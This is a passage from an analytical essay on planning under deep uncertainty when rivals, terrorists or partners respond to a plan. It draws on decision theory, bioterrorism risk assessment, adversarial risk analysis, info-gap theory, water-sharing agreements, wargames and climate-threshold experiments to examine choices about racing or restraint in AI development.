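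A rival's response can also strengthen the case for racing, because the rival may see restraint as a chance to get ahead. If it held back 40 per cent of the time in response to racing and only 20 per cent in response to restraint, racing would be better by 3.6 instead of 2. The critics' argument shows that the table is unreliable when rivals respond, but not which plan it wrongly favours.

### Savage's condition and Jeffrey's example

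Leonard Savage, who proposed minimax regret, knew about this condition. His general theory of choice separates acts, which the chooser controls, from states of the world, which the chooser does not. One of his axioms, the sure-thing principle, requires the choice between two acts to depend only on the states in which their results differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that this requirement is reasonable only when the probabilities of the states do not depend on the act.

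Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* repeats a simple example in which a student reasons that studying for an exam is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. He is right about each case taken separately, but he overlooks that studying affects whether he passes.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey applied the point to nuclear weapons in *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965. A supporter of disarmament might argue that the country should disarm whether or not war comes, because war would be less terrible and peace would be better without nuclear weapons. Jeffrey replied that this conclusion follows only if "the probabilities of the conditions are the same, no matter which act is performed" (quoted in *Commonplaces and Comments 5*, a 2011 blog post on the book). A believer in deterrence rejects that premise because he thinks arming makes war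 less likely.

Titelbaum puts numbers on the example, on the assumption that a rival nation will follow the country's lead.

| Plan | Value, war | Value, peace | Chance of war | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 | 10% | −10 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 | 80% | −30 |

Disarming is better by 50 in both columns, yet arming has the higher expected value. With these values, arming is the better choice only if it raises the chance of peace by more than 50 percentage points. Someone who accepted that deterrence works to some extent, but put the chance of war after disarmament at 50 per cent instead of 80, would still disarm. This is nearly the reverse of the racing table, where the column-by-column comparison favoured the aggressive option and the rival's response could favour restraint. Hawks and doves can therefore both make the mistake of comparing columns without accounting for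 the rival's response.

Jeffrey also considered how the supporter of disarmament could rescue the argument. She could grant that nuclear weapons deter deliberate attacks but claim that they raise the chance of accidental war by as much. War would then be equally likely under both plans, and she could again compare them column by column. Similarly, if a country's restraint on AI reassured one rival government and tempted another to catch up, the two effects might roughly cancel out, and an analyst who ignored both would reach the right answer by luck.

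Decision theorists disagree about what independence requires when two actors think alike but cannot see each other. Suppose the managers of two AI companies trained at the same schools and usually reach the same decision. If one company holds back, that is evidence that the other has too, but not a cause of it. According to *Decision Theory*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, Jeffrey's theory allows column-by-column reasoning only when the act provides no evidence about the state. Causal decision theorists allow it whenever the act does not influence the state. If the companies decide alike 80 per cent of the time, $q$ is 0.8 and $p$ is 0.2. Jeffrey's formula then gives 6.4 for holding back and 3.6 for racing, while a causal theorist would say that the other company has already decided and that racing gains 2 either way. Critics of deep-uncertainty methods don't need to settle this disagreement,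 because a rival that reads the news and changes its plans violates independence on both accounts.

An old way around the problem is to describe the states differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. How long she will live is a bad choice of state, because smoking affects it. Savage would have her use her body's propensity to react to smoking, which she has whether she smokes or not. Those who want to rebuild the planning methods similarly list the ways a rival might respond to each plan. This requires an analyst to know something about how the rival responds, which specialists in terrorism risk found difficult.

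### The dispute over bioterrorism

A 2004 presidential directive required the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years. For its 2006 assessment, DHS used a computer model of the risk of a deliberate release of any of 28 biological agents. The model represented an attack as an event tree, a sequence of branching steps with a probability at each branch, from how often a group begins an attack to whether it attacks again. Experts supplied the probabilities, including those for the terrorists' decisions.

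In 2008 a National Research Council committee, reviewing the model at DHS's request, objected to treating terrorists' decisions as random events. The committee accepted that approach for natural disasters. But it argued that terrorists observe American defences and keep adjusting their tactics to exploit any visible weakness, while the model's probabilities were based on past events. The probability that a terrorist chooses a certain attack should therefore, in the committee's view, be an output of the analysis, not an input. The committee also thought that every assumption in the model would change after a first attack, so DHS could not use it to estimate the effects of a series of attacks.

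The committee proposed several replacements, including a three-stage model. The defender invests in protection that the attacker can see, the attacker chooses the best attack given those investments, and the defender responds with whatever the investments have provided. The committee advised DHS not to base any decision on the existing assessment until DHS had corrected its faults. Some of these faults were unrelated to intelligent adversaries, including mathematical errors, results that DHS had rescaled without explaining how, and a disease model that needed data nobody had. The committee might have rejected the assessment for those faults alone.

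In a technical review of the draft report, DHS (2008) replied that its intelligence analysts had discussed the terrorists' aims and ways of deciding before giving any probabilities. It said the analysts had some incomplete evidence about what real groups choose, and could allow for an enemy's intelligence within a single number. DHS said a member of the committee had defended this idea at a meeting in February 2007. It also said that a simpler analysis, run alongside the event tree, confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the model's priorities.

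Two risk analysts, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell, polled other experts and reviewed the literature for DHS, which included their May 2008 letter to the president of the National Academies as an attachment. DHS concluded from their work that using expert probabilities for terrorists' decisions was reasonable at best and open to scientific debate at worst. The department had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Still, if leading specialists were divided, the committee had presented a disputed position as settled.

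DHS was more persuasive when it criticised the committee's replacements, which assumed an attacker who picks whatever does the most damage. A biological attack has many steps whose effects are hard to foresee. After years of modelling, the US government still could not always predict the results, and a terrorist group could hardly do better. To predict the group's choice, an analyst would need to know what it believes an attack would achieve, and DHS said no such data existed. This also weakens the supporters' argument that a planner can prepare for every enemy by preparing for the worst attack on the list. An attacker who misjudges the damage may choose a different target, and a planner who has spent everything on the worst case may have left that target undefended.

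The two sides were partly answering different questions. An expert may be able to give a good probability for an anthrax attack under today's defences. An official deciding whether to stockpile an anthrax vaccine also needs the probability of the same attack once the stockpile exists and terrorists have heard of it. If she uses one number for both cases, she makes the same mistake as the analyst who used a single $r$ for both rows of the racing table, however carefully the expert chose that number. DHS could have asked its experts for separate probabilities under each defence, but they already had many difficult judgements to make, and this would have multiplied them. In its later *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, DHS promised to adopt the recommendations it considered credible.

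### Attackers who switch targets

Terrorists appear to respond to defences. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that after American airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. A planner who assumed that kidnappings and embassy sieges would stay constant would have counted every prevented hijacking as a pure gain. The detectors may still have been worth having, since the additional attacks may have done less harm than the hijackings prevented, but the fall in hijackings alone isn't enough to judge that.

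In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out how a defender should allocate a budget against chance and against a strategic attacker. Under their assumptions, a defender who faces chance should concentrate resources on the sites where they do the most good, while one who faces a strategic attacker should spread them to reduce the damage at whichever site is most vulnerable. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing the money proportionally.

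In an invented example, a city has ten units of protection to divide between a port and a station. An attack does 100 units of damage to the port if it is unprotected and 60 to the station. Each unit of protection reduces the damage by 10 at the port and by 5 at the station.

| Plan | Damage at the port | Damage at the station | Average if each attack is equally likely | Damage if the attacker chooses |
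|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten units at the port | 0 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Six at the port, four at the station | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If chance decides which site is hit, the city should protect only the port. But if an attacker chooses the site after seeing the defences, the city should split its protection so that both sites are equally unattractive targets.

Wald's rule also leads to the six-four split, as supporters of deep-uncertainty methods would expect, but minimax regret does not. The station would suffer damage of 10 even with all ten units, and an analyst using minimax regret subtracts that 10 before comparing the sites. This makes the station look less urgent, so the analyst shifts protection to the port until the port has about 6.7 units and the station 3.3. The attacker then hits the station and does damage of about 43 instead of 40. Subtracting unavoidable costs made sense in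 the British electricity example because nobody would bring about the hydrogen future to hurt the planner, but an attacker has no reason to disregard unavoidable damage.

The loss in this example is small, and in another it could be larger or zero. But it occurs even though the list of attacks is complete and the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible, the two conditions under which the supporters' argument was strongest.

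### What attackers know

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, go further than the committee and argue that conventional risk assessment, the kind engineers developed for machines and structures, is unjustified in general for terrorism. Terrorists can gather information and research different attacks before deciding what to do, and a defender who relies on conventional estimates does not hedge enough against this.

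Suppose a defender's experts estimate a 10 per cent chance that terrorists will attack a city's water supply, because they doubt that the method works. The terrorists test it. If it fails, they drop the idea, and if it works, they will almost certainly use it. The experts' estimate may fairly summarise what they know, and before the test it may even be right on average. But after the test, the terrorists know whether the method works and the experts do not, and better training in estimating probabilities would not give the experts that information.

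An AI company that restricts dangerous uses of its models is in a similar position. It can estimate how often people will try each known way around the restrictions, but someone who means harm can try many methods in private and use only the one that works. This supports the critics' case against fixed probabilities of attack, but it does not show that the company should avoid testing its restrictions against a wide range of methods, including ones it thinks unlikely, which is roughly what a supporter of RDM would recommend.

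The terrorism literature only partly supports the critics. The National Research Council and Brown and Cox attacked the use of fixed probabilities, which deep-uncertainty methods were largely designed to avoid. In *Coping with Uncertainty in Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2017), Bier and the same Cox call deep-uncertainty methods crucially important for terrorism risk, for instance when nobody knows whether a group looks for the best possible attack or settles for one that is good enough. But the objection to holding the attacker's behaviour fixed while changing the defence also applies to deep-uncertainty methods, because an analyst can make that mistake with a set of unweighted futures as easily as with a set of probabilities.

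Specialists in water planning noticed the difference too. *Acts of Nature and Potential Acts of Terrorists*, a paper about water resource systems, treats terrorist acts as unique episodes and argues that planners cannot assign probabilities to the known acts unless they know all the possible ones. Many standard methods for planning a water supply assume that the future will be essentially like the past. So even in the field that uses deep-uncertainty methods most, drought and sabotage can pose different problems for someone planning the same reservoir.

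### Expectations in the contest over AI

Research on the contest between the United States and China applies the critics' argument most directly to AI. In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds people at a fairly wide range of tasks and can improve itself with little human help. They argue that an all-out race to AGI, driven by the expectation that the first country to reach it will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, would pose serious risks to American security.

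In a podcast that RAND (2026) released in September, Frelinger explained why expectations make the contest between the United States and China unstable. Both countries act on beliefs about the future, so each can easily misread the other, and fears about AGI can reinforce themselves. In the racing table, the rival's response depends on what it believes the country is doing and how much it thinks finishing first is worth. A rival convinced that the winner takes everything may speed up if the country holds back, because it sees a chance to win.

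Much of Frelinger and Mueller's advice would suit a supporter of deep-uncertainty methods, which they are not criticising. They compare the coming years to shooting the rapids of an unmapped river, where survival is a large part of success. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, and keep its long-term options open whatever course the technology takes. They don't propose to win the race or to slow it down. Mueller doubts that governments have much control over the pace of progress, so the racing example, in which a country simply decides to hold back, gives a government more power than he thinks it has.

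The term "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union each feared a surprise attack that would destroy its weapons. By the late 1960s both had weapons that could survive a first strike, so neither had to act at once in a crisis. Misunderstandings became less dangerous because leaders could wait and find out more.

Resilience of this kind would change the better choice in the racing example even if the rival behaved the same way. Suppose the rival holds back 30 per cent of the time if the country races and 45 per cent of the time if the country holds back. With the original benefits, racing is worth 4.4 and holding back 3.6. Now suppose the country has protected itself enough that holding back while the rival races is worth 2 instead of 0. Holding back is then worth 4.7, so the 15-percentage-point difference in the rival's response, which was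 too small before, is enough to make holding back the better choice. A planner can therefore reduce the damage from a wrong guess about the rival without making the guess more accurate.

The objection affects some AI plans much more than others. A ministry that quietly trains an emergency team to shut down a malfunctioning model gives a rival government little to respond to, and an accident will not adapt to the team's training. But other governments and companies will certainly see an export ban or a public pause in development, and supporters of such policies usually hope to change how others behave. An analyst who tests one of these policies by assuming that China or a competing company won't respond leaves out much of the reason for adopting it.

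For those policies, correcting the table means estimating how the rival would respond to each option. Parties who cannot agree on a single forecast of what the rival will do may agree even less about $p$ and $q$. Some researchers have turned to game theory instead, as Root (2026) does for the United States and China in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. A government only needs to know whether the difference between $q$ and $p$ is above or below the threshold. But if its advisers think the chance that the rival would notice and copy its restraint is anywhere from 10% to 50%, their range includes the 25% threshold at which the better choice changes.

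## The case for rebuilding the methods around responding actors

A planner can keep the table of futures and still allow for a responding rival, if each future describes how the rival responds to the country's choice instead of what it ends up doing. "The rival copies the country" works better as a future than "the rival races" because the country's own choice may cause the rival to race. The country doesn't know whether the rival copies it, but racing or holding back won't change whether it does.

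Those who want to rebuild the methods would change the futures in this way and keep the rest of the stress test. They then have to work out which response rules a rival might follow. Most ways of doing this come from research on terrorism, war and water supply. Work on AI has added some games with human players and a proposal for a registry.

### Response rules as futures

In the racing example, a country gets 2 if both sides race, 8 if both hold back, 10 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. Suppose its analysts think the rival follows one of three rules.

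| Rival's response rule | Benefit of racing | Benefit of holding back | Regret of racing | Regret of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always race | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Always hold back | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Copy the country | 2 | 8 | 6 | 0 |

The largest regret is 6 for racing and 2 for holding back, so minimax regret now favours holding back. RDM's counting rule also favours holding back if the country tolerates a regret of 2, because holding back then passes under all three of the rival's possible rules and racing passes under two. Wald's rule still favours racing, because a country that holds back gets nothing if the rival always races.

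Suppose the analysis also includes a rival that does the opposite of whatever the country does. A government might speed up when its competitor pauses, because it sees a chance to win, and give up an expensive race that it expects to lose. Against such a rival, racing yields 10 and holding back yields 0, so holding back has a regret of 10. The largest regret for racing is still 6, so racing is again the recommended plan. The two plans now tie on the count, since each passes under three of the four rules.

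With two choices for the country and two for the rival, these four rules are all there are. Analysts who admit all four have in effect assumed nothing about how the rival responds, and the regret of each plan becomes the best result of the other plan minus its own worst result:

$$8 - 2 = 6 \text{ for racing}, \qquad 10 - 0 = 10 \text{ for holding back}.$$

A plan that was better in every column of the original table can never lose this comparison. Rebuilding the table therefore changes the minimax regret choice only if the analysts have reason to exclude some response rules. The dispute is now about which response rules to include, rather than whether the methods can represent a rival.

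This may be an easier dispute to settle. If the analysts are willing to use probabilities, let $c$ be the chance that the rival copies the country and $k$ the chance that it does the opposite. Holding back is then better when

$$c - k > 0.25,$$

and the chances of the two fixed rules drop out. Two advisers can disagree completely about whether the rival is inclined to race, and still agree on a plan if they agree on how much likelier it is to copy than to do the opposite.

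The list grows quickly, however. If the country can also offer to hold back under inspection, it has three plans, and a rival with two moves can answer them in eight ways. With five plans and four moves, the rival has $4^5$, or 1,024, ways to answer. A computer can test that many, but somebody has to decide which are believable.

### Working out the rival's side of the problem

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA), which dates from 2009, derives the response rule from what the rival wants and believes. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes it as an alternative to classical game theory. A game theorist usually assumes that the players know each other's aims and beliefs, and looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change alone. An analyst using ARA advises only one side. She works through the opponent's decision from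 his point of view and puts a probability distribution on everything she doesn't know about him.

If $d$ is her side's choice and $a$ the opponent's, she wants the probability of each $a$ for each $d$. Her side then takes the choice with the highest expected benefit,

$$\max_d \sum_a p(a \mid d)\, u(d,a).$$

To estimate these probabilities, she draws many possible opponents, each with particular aims and beliefs, and finds each one's best reply to each of her options. Suppose she draws 1,000 possible rivals in the racing example, and 450 would answer restraint with restraint while 150 would answer racing with restraint. Restraint is then worth 3.6 and racing 3.2. DHS faced having to ask its experts for a separate probability of attack under every defence. With ARA, an analyst can instead ask about an opponent's aims once and calculate his reply to each defence.

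The result depends heavily on whether the opponent sees the choice before he replies. If he doesn't, the analyst assigns each of his moves a single probability, whatever her own side does. Provided she thinks each move possible, ARA will then never recommend a plan that another plan beats against every move, according to Banks and colleagues, so it would recommend racing.

The analyst may also be unsure how the opponent makes decisions. The opponent may look for an equilibrium, follow habit or reason a few steps ahead. The analyst can give each possibility a weight, such as a third, and combine the results.

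Level-$k$ models describe the last of these possibilities. A level-0 player acts without considering the other side's strategy. A level-1 player assumes the other side is at level 0 and chooses the best reply. A level-2 player assumes the other side is at level 1. Banks and colleagues give the example of a sealed-bid auction for a rare book, in which a level-2 bidder assumes that her opponent expects her to bid a random, usually high, fraction of what the book is worth to her. With the distribution they chose for that fraction, his best bid is 90 per cent of his own valuation. She doesn't know his valuation, but it is easier to estimate than his bid. Empirical studies they cite suggest that people rarely go beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess.

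A government at level 1 might take a competitor's pause in AI development at face value, while one at level 2 would ask what reaction the competitor wanted. Either government might see only part of the pause, such as a halt in public releases, and not know whether training continues inside the company. Rothschild, McLay and Guikema (2012), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis with Incomplete Information*, extended the level-$k$ approach to cases like this, where one side moves first and the other sees only some of what it did. They say the approach needs fairly little computation and expert judgement.

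### Bounds instead of probabilities

ARA needs probabilities, but the parties to a deeply uncertain decision may be unable to agree on them. McLay, Rothschild and Guikema addressed this in a second paper, *Robust Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2012), which combines level-$k$ reasoning with robust optimisation. In robust optimisation, a cautious player knows only the range in which a quantity lies and prepares for the worst value in that range. Of the models of adversaries, this one is closest to the deep-uncertainty methods.

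A bound on the attacker's preferences can reduce the damage a defender suffers, as the example of the city with a port and a station shows. The city has ten units of protection. If it knows only that the attacker will choose the site, its best split is six for the port and four for the station, with damage of 40 at either. Now suppose its intelligence officers agree that the attacker values damage at the station, where there are crowds and cameras, at least one and a half times as highly as damage at the port, though they can't say how much more. The city moves one unit from the port to the station, so that each has five, and an attack would do damage of 50 at the port or 35 at the station. The attacker values the damage at the station at 52.5 or more, compared with 50 at the port, so he attacks the station, and the city loses 35 instead of 40.

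If the officers are wrong and the attacker values both sites equally, he attacks the port and the city loses 50. A bound on the attacker's aims lets the city leave one site weaker, which increases its losses if the bound is wrong. The model also depends on assumptions that he reasons a certain number of steps ahead and chooses his best reply.

*A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) applies several kinds of risk analysis, including event trees, decision trees and game theory, to the same example of screening shipping containers for radioactive material. Merrick and Parnell found that directly judging how likely an attacker was to make each choice was complex, especially since attackers adapt to the screening. Methods that model the attacker's decision, including adversarial risk analysis (ARA), broke this judgement into smaller ones and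 showed how the risk shifted when the defender changed the screening. This is a good reason to prefer such methods, but because the example was only illustrative, the comparison cannot show which method best predicts what real smugglers do, only which makes the analyst's reasoning clearest.

For AI, the smaller judgements are still hard. An analyst would need to estimate how much a rival country's leaders value being first, how likely they think an accident is, and what they believe about the other side. Advisers who disagree about the rival's behaviour will probably disagree about these judgements too, although they may discover which one divides them. The rival may also mislead them on purpose. *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025) describes opponents who hide information and spread false information, and says ARA only partly removes the need for each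 side to know the other's aims. The two traditions could be combined by running ARA with several different pictures of the rival and treating each resulting response rule as a separate future.

### How wrong the estimate can be

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, measures how far an estimate can be wrong before a plan fails. *Dealing with uncertainty in strategic decision-making* (Ben-Haim, 2015) advises defence planners to identify the outcomes they cannot do without, then choose the decision that secures them over the widest range of surprises.

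Take the earlier estimates that the rival holds back 60 per cent of the time in response to restraint and 10 per cent in response to racing, which make holding back worth 4.8 and racing 2.8. If the country needs at least 3, racing fails even when the estimates are exactly right. Holding back succeeds as long as

$$8(0.6 - h) \ge 3,$$

where $h$ is the error in the first estimate, so it can withstand an error of 22.5 percentage points. A country that needs only 2 should race instead, because racing yields at least that whatever the rival does, and holding back yields it only while the error stays below 35 points. The country can make this choice without saying how likely an error of any size is.

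Ben-Haim (2026), in *Asymmetric uncertainty and strategic interaction*, studies conflicts in which both sides face serious uncertainty but one faces much more. He distinguishes robust satisficing, which protects an essential outcome against bad surprises, from opportune windfalling, which tries to exploit good ones. He proves that the side facing more uncertainty has worse robustness for its critical outcomes but better prospects of a windfall.

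The racing numbers show why both can hold. Suppose the country would regard a benefit of 6 as a windfall. Holding back would yield it if the rival turned out to be 15 points more restrained than estimated. A second country has the same estimates, but its errors tend to be twice as large because it has poorer intelligence. An error of any given size is therefore only half as surprising for this country. This makes its plan less secure against an error of 22.5 points, but it also makes the windfall easier to reach, since that requires an error of 15 points in its favour.

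A government that understands its rival poorly might therefore be tempted to gamble, and perhaps analysts should include such a rival on their list. The propositions concern how much error each side can withstand or needs, and do not show that governments act this way. Ben-Haim discusses the Cuban missile crisis and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, but only qualitatively. Earlier, Ben-Haim and Hipel (2002) used info-gap models to represent uncertainty about what the parties to a conflict prefer, with the missile crisis and the game of chicken as examples.

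A web essay, *When the Info-Gap Spin Goes Marching in!*, argues that info-gap's measure of robustness is a simple case of Wald's maximin rule. On this view, the measure suits small disturbances around a good estimate but is useless when the estimate is poor and the range of possibilities is vast. The racing example supports this criticism, because every calculation above starts from a rival that leans towards copying. A rival that always does the opposite is 60 points away from one estimate and 90 from the other, so an analyst who stops at 22.5 points never tests it. Info-gap suits a government that knows its rival fairly well and wants to know how much worse off an error would leave it, but it helps less in deciding which response rules to include.

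### Partners who might leave a joint plan

Some water planning researchers have started to treat other actors as decision makers. Neighbouring water utilities can save money by sharing supplies in a drought and building reservoirs together, and a joint plan may perform well in thousands of simulated futures. But the simulation usually assumes that every utility keeps to the agreement. Gold, Reed and colleagues examine in *Power and Pathways* whether such plans are also stable, given that some partners have more power than others.

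A defection test starts with the joint plan and lets one utility change its own part to suit itself while the others keep to theirs. If $\rho_i$ is the share of futures in which utility $i$ meets its goals, the plan $x$ is stable when no utility can gain by switching alone to some other part $x_i'$:

$$\rho_i(x_i', x_{-i}) \le \rho_i(x) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Suppose two towns share a reservoir, and the agreed plan keeps both supplied in 90 futures out of 100. If the larger town ignores the agreed limits on watering gardens, it is supplied in 95 futures and the smaller town in only 70. The figure of 90 was never reliable for the smaller town because it assumed that both towns would follow the plan, and simulating more varied droughts would not have fixed that. The smaller town might do better with a plan that succeeds in only 85 futures but gives the larger town no reason to abandon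 it.

Partners can also fall short of an agreement without meaning to break it. In *Evaluating Implementation Uncertainties and Defining Safe Operating Spaces*, Lau, Reed and Gold (2023) studied this kind of uncertainty in multi-city water plans.

Two AI companies that agree to delay a risky model are in a position much like the towns', and an analyst could test their agreement in the same way before relying on it. With this borrowed method, deep-uncertainty analysts can include a partner's incentives without giving up their simulations. It works for the utilities because the analyst knows each one's goals and what it can build. She would know much less about competing AI companies, and even less about a foreign government's laboratories. The test also assumes that the other partners carry on as before when one defects, but a rival AI company might well drop its own delay within days.

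### Games with human players

When analysts cannot calculate how an actor will respond, they can ask people to play that actor and observe what they choose. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a 2026 report on its "Societal Warfare" games, describes seven two-hour sessions held between June 2025 and April 2026. The players, who included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, played members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. In the scenario, China ran an information campaign that exploited American anger about AI's safety and its effect on jobs, and then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Notetakers recorded each discussion on a standard template, and the researchers looked for themes that recurred across sessions.

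Players struggled to decide in time who was responsible and how to respond, because protest, foreign influence, cyber intrusion and physical attack were hard to tell apart. They doubted that conventional diplomatic, economic and cyber responses would be enough. They also concluded that hostile messages worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing.

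A planner can learn something from these findings about how American officials might respond to China, but little about how China would respond to them, because the scenario fixed China's actions. To learn China's response rule, the researchers would have to let a team with knowledge of Chinese policy choose China's moves, and run the game under different American policies. Even if the true rates were 60 and 10 per cent, as in the racing example, they would need about twenty games under each policy to measure the gap to within 25 percentage points.

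Seven sessions are too few to establish how often players would make a given choice. Even if they made the same choice in all seven, the true rate could be as low as about 65 per cent by the usual statistical standard, and that assumes the players are a random sample of the people who would make the real decision. The sessions are better suited to showing that a response is possible. If one experienced team, playing seriously, responds to a competitor's pause by speeding up, the analyst has a reason to put that rule on the list and can read the players' reasoning in the notes. Not seeing the response in seven sessions would be a poor reason to leave it off.

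### A registry of responses

Planners could also ask the actors what they would do. Mengesha proposed a Scenario Response Registry in March 2026. A public authority would keep a library of crisis scenarios chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file a plan for each scenario, stating what threshold would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside for it. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. For example, a developer might plan to rely on a cloud provider to shut down a model, while the provider planned to wait for a court order. Both would learn of the conflict before an emergency.

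Some developers have published if-then commitments, though mostly about their own safeguards. Mengesha wants actors to disclose both the trigger and the reasoning that leads from a warning to an action. Companies with good filings could receive lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Companies might also post bonds, which they would lose if they reached a declared trigger and failed to act. A first version would need only a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises.

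The proposal rests partly on the climate experiments in which uncertainty about a catastrophic threshold made contributions collapse. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each could contribute by buying up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member of the group 5 cents, but everyone lost €15 if the group bought fewer than a threshold number of chips. Before buying, the players announced to the group how many chips they intended to buy, and everyone knew that these pledges were not binding.

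When players knew the threshold was 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided the catastrophe. When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, catastrophe was certain for 16 of 20 groups and at least 80 per cent likely for the other four. In each condition, half the groups were also uncertain about the size of the loss, which varied between €10 and €20, but this made no significant difference.

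Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. A player who withholds an expensive chip saves €1 and gives up the 5 cents it would have earned, for a gain of 95 cents. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of $w$ chips, withholding one chip raises the chance of catastrophe by $1/w$, at an expected cost of €15$/w$. Contributing therefore pays only when

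$$\frac{15}{w} \ge 0.95, \quad \text{or} \quad w \le 15.8.$$

Five hundred students took part, a hundred for each of five ranges.

| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

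The six other groups in the second row had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. In the last row, one group lowered the probability of catastrophe by 7 per cent. The change occurs between a range of 10 and a range of 20, as the theory predicts. The results in the first and last rows match those of the 2012 paper exactly, so the two papers appear to share those sessions and should not count as independent tests for those rows.

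The experiments support the registry less than Mengesha suggests. He blames the collapse on uncertainty about both the threshold's location and its consequences, but only uncertainty about the location mattered. The experiments also didn't test his explanation that players doubted one another, because Barrett and Dannenberg varied what players knew about the threshold, not what they knew about each other. When the range is wide, a player gains by withholding expensive chips even if she is certain that everyone else will contribute in full, so telling her what the others will do would not remove that incentive.

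The pledges in the experiment resembled filings in a registry without bonds, in that everyone could see them and nobody had to keep them. They worked when the threshold was known and mostly failed when it was very uncertain, as it usually is with AI. This is evidence against Mengesha's view that openness may be enough to improve coordination substantially, and it supports his proposal for bonds. In the experiment with the widest range of possible thresholds, a player gained 95 cents by withholding an expensive chip and lost 15 cents through the added risk, so a bond of more than 80 cents a chip would have made keeping the pledge worthwhile. Barrett and Dannenberg likewise conclude that countries need enforcement when a threshold is very uncertain, and point to the trade restrictions that protected the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol.

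Students playing once for a few euros differ from companies that deal with the same regulators for years and have reputations to lose. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a 2025 paper that reviews the later experiments, groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. Disclosure alone can also fix some of what the registry would uncover, like the cloud provider waiting for a court order, because these are misunderstandings between parties who want the same thing.

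### Why actors prefer to stay vague

Mengesha acknowledges that many actors would rather not file. Companies keep bargaining power with regulators and competitors by leaving their intentions unclear, and a written trigger limits what managers can do later under competitive pressure. Governments and companies both have reasons to conceal what their systems can do. A precise trigger can also help an opponent. If a government announced that it would intervene after an AI-enabled attack on ten hospitals, an attacker could limit the attack to nine. The proposal would therefore restrict access to the filings, but the authority holding them would become a target for foreign intelligence services.

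Some actors gain more from vagueness than others. Suppose the rival in the racing example faces the same benefits as the country. A rival that would copy the country wants everyone to know it, because the country may then hold back and both get 8 instead of 2. A rival that intends to race whatever the country does also wants people to think it would copy, since it gets 10 if the country holds back and only 2 if the country races. Both would file the same plan, so a planner could not tell them apart from their filings.

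A bond would separate honest promises from dishonest ones. Once the country has held back, a rival that breaks its promise gets 10 instead of 8, so it would keep the promise if breaking it meant losing a bond worth more than 2. A refusal to post a bond would also be some evidence that the promise was dishonest, though some honest companies might refuse because they feared a dispute over whether a trigger had been reached. The planner could respond to a refusal by testing plans against a wider set of response rules for that actor.

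Someone must be able to check whether the rival raced and take the money if it did. A national regulator could do both with companies under its own law, but no authority could do so with the United States and China, and Mengesha considers a global arrangement unrealistic for now. He would begin with registries inside single countries and agreements between friendly governments, then expand as trust grows. Until then, a registry could narrow the list of response rules for domestic companies and agencies but would do little to narrow it for the rival governments in the racing example. Without other evidence about those governments, analysts would have to keep the rule that the rival does the opposite, and so would still advise racing.

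## How physical the uncertainty in water planning is

The contrast between AI and water planning depends on water being the easy case, where scientists understand the physics, the important quantities change slowly, and neither a river nor the sea reacts to a plan. If all of that is true, success with reservoirs is very little evidence that the same methods will work for AI. But if water planners have long dealt with disputed physics, and with people who react to what they build, they have already faced some of the difficulties that critics raise about AI. Each of these claims about water needs its own test, since scientists can be unsure how ice behaves and still be certain that it won't respond to a sea wall.

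### Sea level

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, projects that sea level will likely rise 44 to 76 centimetres above its 1995 to 2014 average by 2100 under medium emissions. Carbon Brief's *The challenges in projecting future global sea levels* (2026) reports that the IPCC does not rule out a larger rise, because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* reports that, for a case the IPCC considers unlikely but very damaging, the 83rd percentile of its projection is 1.61 metres, more than three and a half times the bottom of the likely range.

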